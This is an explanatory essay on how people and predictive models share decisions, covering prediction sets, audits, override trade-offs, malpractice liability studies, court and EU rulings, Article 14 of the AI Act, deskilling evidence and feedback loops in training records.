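When there are many possible answers, a model can rule out the unlikely ones and leave the choice among the rest to a person. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed requiring experts to choose from such a shortlist, called a prediction set, so that they don't have to work out when to trust the model.

Suppose a model gives four possible diagnoses probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, and the designer wants the system to show a set of diagnoses that includes the right one in 90% of cases. She looks at past cases that the model wasn't trained on and finds that in 90% of them, the model gave the right diagnosis a probability of at least 8%. The system therefore shows every diagnosis with a probability of 8% or more, which is three in this case. For a patient with one diagnosis at 96%, it would show only that one. This method, called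 conformal prediction, includes the right diagnosis in roughly 90% of cases as long as new patients resemble the old ones. A larger set leaves out the right diagnosis less often but makes it harder to choose among them.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people sort images into 16 categories with the help of a model that gave them a set of likely answers. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the set, while others could also pick an answer outside it. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate at every competitive set size. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that people who could answer outside the set found the right answer there less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained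 the right answer. The participants were online workers looking at everyday objects, so the result may not hold for doctors who know things about a patient that the model doesn't.

The same approach can guide a series of actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 1,600 people fought a wildfire by choosing which burning square to put out next. An AI scored every square, and the system blocked those that scored well below the best one. With the best setting, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The gain over the AI is small, and the researchers picked that setting from dozens, which tends to exaggerate a small difference. Still, the AI was much better than unaided players, and in that situation ordinary advice usually fails to produce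 complementarity.

### The model decides and people audit

An organisation can also let the model make every decision and have people check a sample. AutoAnalysis works roughly this way. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did a separate AI agent built on another company's model. The agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

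Thirty papers is a small sample. If one paper in ten contained a wrong number, an auditor who checked 30 would still have about a 4% chance of finding none. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 100 is wrong, an auditor would need to check about 300 papers and find no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues call their audits a sanity check and note that models from different families may make the same mistakes.

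The sample also has to include cases in which the model had high confidence, because auditors who look only at doubtful cases will miss its confident errors. The auditors need checking too, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, suggest planting known errors and counting how many the auditors catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors and also find 6 real ones, there were probably about 10 real errors in total, provided that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

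Auditing suits reversible decisions. AutoAnalysis can correct a wrong number in its next run, but an audit can't undo a needless operation.

### Should people set the goals and models make the estimates?

These arrangements all divide up the work of finding the right answer. Another proposal is that models estimate what will happen while people decide what to aim for and how much risk to accept. The main argument is that people can check estimates against outcomes, and models' estimates are increasingly more accurate than people's. But outcomes can't settle value judgements, such as whether a missed infection is nine times as bad as a needless prescription. Margondai and colleagues add an economic argument that as prediction gets cheaper, knowing what to aim for becomes more valuable, at least in some jobs.

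The antibiotic software that Howard and colleagues built works this way, and a hospital could change the clinicians' weights in it without retraining anything.

People make value choices before a model produces any estimate, so the division of judgement between people and models is not entirely clean. When developers trained a model to predict medical costs instead of illness, they determined which patients would count as needy, and changing the threshold later could not fully undo that. The arrangements above also depend on developers' value choices. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on deferral, trained systems to balance accuracy against fairness between groups, so the balance a developer chose affected which cases went to a person.

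Prediction sets also involve this kind of choice. Suppose that using them raises a doctor's accuracy from 76 to 85 patients in 100. They correct 12 wrong diagnoses but spoil 3 right ones, because they leave out the diagnosis she would have chosen. Someone has to decide whether helping 12 patients justifies harming 3 others. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows how a designer can limit how often such harm happens, and finds that a stricter limit can reduce accuracy. Setting that limit is as much a value judgement as setting a treatment threshold, but a doctor using the system would probably never learn that anyone had set it.

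A person may also override a model because of her values, as with the banker who lent to a long-standing customer, or because she estimates the risk differently. An organisation can check estimates against outcomes, and it can discuss values and perhaps change its threshold for similar cases, but only if it records the reason for each override.

People may also let a model influence their values. In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, the agent's random preferences strongly affected what the analysts chose to measure, which is partly a choice about what matters. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) offers less direct evidence from versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take or give up a guaranteed reward, and a larger reward depends on what a predictor expected them to do. Across several scenarios, people gave up the guaranteed reward in 10.6% of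 cases when nobody had predicted their choice, 26.7% when they believed an AI had, and 36.6% when they believed a human expert had.

This shows that believing in a prediction can change what people choose, but not that they adopt an AI's values. Philosophers disagree about whether giving up the guaranteed reward is a mistake, and the human expert had the larger effect. The evidence from Anthropic's trial is more worrying, and suggests that people should settle their goals and thresholds before they see a model's recommendation, preferably before they see the case.

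### When overrides do more harm than good

Even if people set the goals, it doesn't follow that they should also make the final decision in each case. The argument against this is that as models become more accurate, human overrides will do more harm than good. Margondai and colleagues argue that unstructured human review of a stronger model already makes results worse. They cite a trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models have since improved far more than doctors have.

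As with cognitive forcing, overrides that help with a poor model can do harm with a good one. Suppose a person corrects 60% of a model's errors but also wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers:

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers overruled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 40 | +80 |
| 92% | 48 | 46 | +2 |
| 95% | 30 | 48 | −18 |
| 99% | 6 | 50 | −44 |

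The true picture may be worse, because the errors that remain in a very accurate model are probably harder to notice.

The hybrid confirmation tree has the same weakness, because two people who agree can outvote a model that is more likely to be right. If each person is right 80% of the time, the odds that each is right are 4 to 1. When they agree, and their errors are unrelated, the odds that they are right rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A model more accurate than that does better alone. Evidence from working courts also suggests that a model can do better alone, since about 90% of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the risk tool they were overriding.

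These calculations count all errors equally. In the row for 95% accuracy, overrides would still be worthwhile if each model error did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as each human error. The calculations also assume that the model is as accurate in use as it was in tests. In Allegheny County, hotline workers were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had corrupted. If they had not been allowed to override the scores, the county would have acted on every corrupted one.

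People can contribute information without making the final decision. In an experiment by Yáñez and colleagues, neuroscientists were less accurate than the models, but their answers still improved the result when a formula decided how much weight to give them. Danish doctors' prescribing decisions also improved a model's predictions of infection. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against giving people a general right to override models than against using what they know.

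Where a model is clearly more accurate than the person, an organisation could ask her for her own estimate before showing her the model's, then combine the two using a fixed rule. It could then allow overrides only for stated reasons, such as a faulty input or an important fact missing from the records, and check how often each reason was justified where the outcomes become known.

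## Who is responsible when a person follows or overrides a model?

Letting people override a model for good reasons achieves little if they are afraid to do it. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, published by the news site Axios on 23 November, that doctors may have reason to be afraid. In simulated malpractice trials, jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had spotted it.

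Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the underlying study, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that no AI was used, that an AI had also found nothing, or that an AI had found the abnormality. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

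In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI and 72.9% did when the AI had found the bleed, although the radiologist made the same mistake both times. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

Suppose a radiologist considers only her own losses. A needless follow-up scan costs her 1 unit, a lost lawsuit costs her 20, and every missed bleed ends up before a jury. The threshold formula then gives the risk above which she would order the scan:

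| What the AI did | Jurors siding with the patient | Her expected loss from a missed bleed | Her threshold for a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 11.2 | 8.2% |
| Found the bleed | 73% | 14.6 | 6.4% |
| Found nothing | 50% | 10.0 | 9.1% |
| Found nothing, and jurors knew its error rate | 33% | 6.7 | 13.0% |

If she puts a patient's risk at 7% after taking the AI's flag into account, she orders the scan, though she would not have ordered one at the same risk without an AI. The jury imposes the extra penalty, Δ, that McLaughlin and Spiess added to the judge's decision. The third row suggests that she may also have some legal protection for doing nothing when the AI finds nothing, though the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

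Jurors also see an unrepresentative set of overrides. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, of which 20 show a bleed. The radiologist correctly dismisses 75 of the 80 false alarms and wrongly dismisses 2 of the bleeds. Only those two patients have a reason to sue, and the AI was right about both. Jurors can learn something about the other 75 dismissals from the AI's error rate, and Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew that rate.

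A radiologist who is less accurate than the AI should probably override it less often, so pressure to follow a model isn't always harmful. But this pressure depends on which mistake leads to a lawsuit, not on who is more accurate. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) cites research finding that doctors already order extra tests and referrals to protect themselves legally. With the sepsis model whose alerts were right 13% to 26% of the time, a doctor who treated every flagged patient to be safe would treat about three to seven people without sepsis for each one who had it.

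### What protects a doctor?

A radiologist seems less likely to be blamed for a missed diagnosis if she reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study from March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors considered the same missed bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care. When she had looked both before and after the flag, 53% did. The second scenario added both an independent first look and an extra look, so jurors may have been crediting her for looking twice rather than for looking independently. Either way, the legal incentive here is to read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer, which may also reduce over-reliance but takes more of the radiologist's time.

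Other experiments have tested whether it is safer to follow the AI or to follow standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German ones. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The table shows how reasonable people thought the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

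| Who judged | Standard advice: accepted / rejected | Unusual advice: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.8 / 3.9 | 5.1 / 4.6 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.5 / 4.7 | 5.2 / 5.0 |
| German public | 5.2 / 4.7 | 4.8 / 4.9 |
| German doctors | 6.0 / 5.3 | 6.1 / 5.8 |

All four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it and giving the standard dose brought the doctor no clear advantage in any group, though legal scholars had expected this to be the safe choice. The 2020 participants slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the unusual advice. The German doctors' answers suggest that replacing juries with medical experts wouldn't remove the pressure to follow the advice.

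These participants read a short summary and heard no opposing experts, so real trials could go differently. Richard Anderson, who runs a large American malpractice insurer, warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that following an AI away from standard care can expose a doctor to legal risk, though he has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI. Another executive at the same company said in Medical Economics (2025) that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI. With so few cases to go on, doctors are for now responding to what they imagine a jury would do.

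### Moving the liability elsewhere

Software companies can protect themselves from liability by leaving the final decision to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

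In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, called for laws that would protect doctors who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. Developers would have to carry insurance and disclose performance data, and a hospital or insurer that required staff to use a product would be responsible for the harm caused by the product's errors. The AMA points out that a doctor may be unable to tell when a recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results.

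The details of such a law would strongly affect reliance on the tool. If the law protected a doctor who followed the tool but not one who overrode it, following would become even safer for the doctor. It would not have that effect if it protected any decision the doctor had properly checked and recorded.

A more radical proposal would make the AI company the provider of care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, under which states would license companies to diagnose and treat patients with AI, in some cases without a human supervising each one. The company would have the same kind of legal relationship with a patient as a doctor has. It would first get a provisional licence, and would get a full one only if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably careful human provider.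 Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician. The bill would at least avoid blaming a doctor for a decision she had no real part in, but a state that missed a 90-day deadline would have to issue the provisional licence based on the company's sworn statement.

### A score at sentencing: *State v. Loomis*

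American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so a defendant who thinks a judge relied too much on a risk score has to appeal, as Eric Loomis did in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The case arose from a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision, and mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him high risk.

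Loomis argued that the court's use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process. The company that sold COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how the score had been calculated. He also argued that a sentence should be based on him as an individual rather than on a group of similar people, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain what other factors support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, that nobody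 had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial disparities.

To follow these limits, a judge must read a score and then keep it from deciding the outcome. An appeal court can check whether the judge gave other reasons, but not whether she would have found them persuasive if the score had been low. In Anthropic's trial, analysts sincerely gave reasons for choices that a coin flip had largely determined. The court also adopted the warnings as a remedy for over-reliance without evidence that they work. A judge who learns that a tool has never been validated locally still doesn't know whether its scores are too high or too low, or by how much.

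### When the score is the decision: SCHUFA

European law treats a decision differently depending on how much influence a score has in practice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then she can usually demand that a human look at her case.

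SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the estimate to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores. The EU court was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. An applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked. The agency that did know would owe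 her nothing under the rule on automated decisions.

The ruling makes a legal duty depend on reliance, which researchers can measure, but the court set no figure for how strong the influence must be. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, even if an employee signs each letter. Judges in Dane County, who often departed from the PSA's recommendations, would be a weak example. Companies may respond by having staff override a few scores at random, which would make their decisions look more human without making them better.

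In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A company could instead explain how different data would have changed the result, which would also give an employee reviewing the case something to check.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

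The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating oversight itself. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in credit, policing, courts and medical devices. Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

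- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

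Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual for a law in mentioning automation bias, but awareness is a weak requirement, since teaching doctors about common errors helps less than measures taken when they make decisions. The article also requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risk, which leaves room for stronger measures. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but finding out whether staff notice bad advice takes an experiment. If a hospital planted 50 wrong recommendations and staff caught 30, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would still run from about 45% to 74%.

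None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
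| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

A bank could therefore keep using a credit model that was on the market before December 2027 without ever having to meet Article 14, as long as the design stayed much the same. The new regulation also replaced organisations' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures to support that understanding.

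One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and the articles around it.

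### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rest on the assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

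Green argues that people mostly can't oversee models effectively, citing experiments in which they defer to bad advice and override good advice. If he is right, an oversight rule fails to protect people and also makes a questionable tool acceptable, because a legislature or court that would otherwise have rejected the tool approves it on the condition that a human has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can then blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. *Loomis* fits this description well, since the court had serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use on the understanding that judges would treat it with caution.

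His alternative is to make institutions responsible for oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan.

Some field evidence is more favourable to human oversight than Green's argument suggests. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared workers alone, workers with an algorithm, and an estimate of what the algorithm would have done alone. Racial, ethnic and economic disparities in who was investigated were smallest when workers had the algorithm. Hotline workers in Allegheny County also resisted many faulty scores. These results count against the general claim that people can't supervise algorithms, but they are compatible with Green's remedy, under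 which an agency with such evidence could present it and go ahead.

The remedy has practical problems, though. Overseers' habits change, as those of the radiologists checking for lung clots did by their second year, so proof gathered before adoption can go out of date and agencies would need to repeat the test. Waiting for proof also prolongs the harm if the existing decisions are bad. New York's judges jailed people without having to show that they could predict missed hearings, and requiring evidence only for the new arrangement favours the old one even where it does more harm. A fairer rule would require a comparison between the two, which a randomized pilot could provide.

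### Should a named person still answer for the decision?

Even if people are poor supervisors of models, there are reasons to keep someone responsible for the decision. A patient or defendant may have information that no record contains, and needs to be able to give it to somebody who can change the decision. Responsibility also gives people a reason to check the model's estimate, so removing a doctor's liability entirely could increase over-reliance.

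But naming someone as responsible doesn't give her control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system she could barely influence fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a more demanding condition, that a system's behaviour must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A radiologist with two minutes per scan, and no say over the cut-off at which the AI flags a scan, doesn't meet that condition for the AI's errors. The medical director who chose the software, set the cut-off and decided how many scans each radiologist reads comes much closer to meeting it.

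The director can't take the radiologist's place as the person responsible, because someone who reviews a system's overall results learns late about harm to a particular patient. So a hospital probably needs to name both as responsible. The radiologist would answer for whether she examined the scan properly and recorded why she disagreed with the AI, and the director for whether the hospital had tested the system with its own staff and given them time to disagree. A jury could then consider how well the radiologist checked the scan instead of whether her conclusion matched the AI's.

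## What happens after years of relying on models?

A radiologist can take responsibility for how well she checked a scan only if she can still read one without help. Most experiments on reliance last about an hour, which is too short to show whether years of using a model weaken that skill. They are also too short to show what happens when a hospital retrains a model on records that its advice has already changed, or when doctors everywhere use the same model and make the same mistakes.

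### Do experienced people lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen, but it was switched on only on some days. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

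This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from more than a third of the records. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates came from an unusually good three months.

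Another of the study's results suggests that the patients had changed. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% from before it arrived. Trials have usually found that AI raises detection, so if doctors had got worse only at working without it, the figure with AI should have been above 28.4%. The gap could be due to chance, but fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain it at least as well as a loss of skill would.

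Two later studies found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
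| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results before and after AI differed by more than chance could explain. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about five points to a rise of about two.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The decline in Poland may therefore reflect a temporary drop in attention rather than a lost skill. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding those. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so any extra misses were probably among the less dangerous growths.

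Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths. The researchers matched the two groups of patients on recorded characteristics but did not assign them to rooms at random, so the rooms without AI may also have received sicker patients.

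The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of skill loss in medicine.

### Do beginners learn less?

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment by Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers wrote two features using a Python library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, they averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI group finished the features about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

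Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged less than 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged at least 65%. But people chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more eager to learn. The quiz also tested only what people remembered minutes after a short task, so it doesn't show what they could do a year later.

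*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a larger experiment on school mathematics that supports the idea that the design of the help matters. Access to ordinary ChatGPT raised pupils' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without that loss. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with AI did better on a writing test the next day than those who practised alone. People can learn from reading a good cover letter, but they may need to get stuck on some errors to learn how to find them.

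Among professionals, the results are mixed. Yao reports that after a three-month trial, patent lawyers did a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI during the trial did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. In a call centre, workers still handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it.

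It is well established that beginners can learn less from a task when they hand it to AI, but it is unclear how much skill a profession would lose over a decade. For colonoscopy, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* identifies trainees' later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

### Why rare errors are the hardest case

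If a model is always available and nearly always right, forgetting how to do its job might do little harm, as with long division. Losing the skill matters most where an organisation keeps a person to catch the model's rare errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and a skilled doctor catches 15 of those errors. After years of relying on the model, she catches only 8. The number of errors that reach patients rises from 5 to 12, but overall accuracy falls only from 99.5% to 98.8%, which a hospital could easily overlook.

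In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft, long before machine learning was widely used. She argued that operators who only watch an automatic system lose the practice they need to take it over, even though they must do so when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary work. The first operators of an automated plant may manage because they used to run it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

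Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. A hospital could have doctors read some scans without AI and give them past cases in which the model was wrong. Bainbridge warns against making a live system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. It is therefore better to use known errors in training sessions, or in audits that staff know about, than to insert them unannounced into live advice.

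Having doctors work without AI also lets a hospital measure their skill, but this takes many cases. The hospital would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Few individual doctors do that many in a few months, so the hospital would have to pool their results or wait longer.

The quality of assisted work is a poor substitute for such a test. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small website with either an AI agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only general help. Among students with the agent, those with weaker backgrounds produced code as accurate as that of stronger students but understood it less well, so an employer who saw only the finished websites couldn't have told which students were weaker.

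### When advice changes the records

Even if doctors keep their skills, the data that hospitals use to check a model can become misleading. In a hypothetical hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have a warning sign in their blood tests. Without extra treatment, 40% of these patients deteriorate, compared with 5% of the others. A model learns this pattern and alerts doctors to the 200. The doctors treat them all, which prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations in this group.

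| | Before the warnings | With the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the sign who deteriorate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The model still gives the 200 patients a risk of 40%, but with treatment only 10% of them deteriorate, so it looks badly calibrated. The hospital retrains it on the new records, and the new version gives them a risk of 10%. That matches the records exactly, so the new version easily beats the old one in a test. But if doctors treat only patients whose risk is above 20%, they will stop treating this group, and 80 of the next 200 patients with the sign will deteriorate instead of 20. The new version does better in the test because its estimates are for patients who get treatment, but doctors are using them to decide who needs treatment.

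A model can also look accurate because its warnings affect which cases doctors find. Suppose 10% of patients on every ward have a mild infection that usually clears up unnoticed. A useless model flags all 200 patients on one ward and none of the 800 elsewhere. Doctors test everyone it flags but only a quarter of the rest. They find 20 infections among the 200 and 20 among the 800, so the recorded rates are 10% and 2.5%. The flagged patients appear to have four times the risk of the others, and a new version trained on these records would learn to flag the same ward.

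Something similar could happen with the sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used, which requires a culture and antibiotics for a case to be recorded. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct.

If using AI lowers doctors' performance without it, trials could also be misleading. In the Polish centres, detection was 25.3% on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it, which makes AI appear to help, but both rates are lower than the 28.4% from before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same decline may have occurred in earlier trials, which would exaggerate AI's benefit. This depends on their finding being a real loss of performance, which the Norwegian and Japanese results make less certain.

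Arithmetic is enough to show that feedback can distort records, but the size of the distortion in a particular hospital depends on how strongly staff respond to the scores and how well the treatment works. To detect it, the hospital needs to store each score with its date, whether anyone saw it, and what they did next. It can then estimate risk with and without treatment separately, if some similar patients went untreated. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, the records can't show what would have happened to those patients without treatment, as with selective labels.

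The hospital could then use records from before the warnings began, though these become outdated. It could also randomly hide the warning for a small share of patients near the threshold, where doctors are unsure whether treatment does more good than harm. Hiding it for patients at very high risk would be hard to justify. In the infection example, the hospital could more simply test 100 randomly chosen patients from the other wards. It would find about 10 infections, far more than the 2 or 3 expected from the recorded rate.

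### When everyone uses the same model

A second opinion helps because two doctors seldom make the same mistake, but using the same model can make shared mistakes more common even as it makes each doctor more accurate. Suppose a doctor working alone is wrong in 15% of cases, and a model is wrong in 10%. With the model's advice, she is wrong in 70% of the cases where the model is wrong and 3% of those where it is right, so her overall error rate falls to 9.7%. The table assumes that two doctors have no reason besides the shared model to make the same mistakes, and that a patient is safe if either doctor is right.

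| Two doctors per case | Error rate of each doctor | Cases per 1,000 in which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses a model | 15% and 15% | 23 |
| Both use the same model | 9.7% and 9.7% | 50 |
| They use different models with unrelated errors | 9.7% and 9.7% | 9 |
| Only one uses a model | 9.7% and 15% | 15 |

Each doctor makes about a third fewer mistakes with the shared model, but more than twice as many mistakes get past both of them. A hospital that measured only individual accuracy would see an improvement. Real doctors' mistakes overlap even without AI, so the harm from sharing a model would usually be smaller than this.

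The same problem can affect whole institutions. If five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers for unrelated reasons, all five refuse only one such borrower in 100,000. If all five follow the same credit score, they all refuse the same 10%, and applying to another bank no longer protects those borrowers from the first bank's mistake.

Yao cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues that supports part of this argument. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike, because they stopped using some of the knowledge they had and the AI lacked. As a result, groups of people with AI were far less effective than groups without it. The study shows that this effect can occur, but it does not measure how much harm it does in hospitals or banks, which depends on how often people there accept the model's mistakes.

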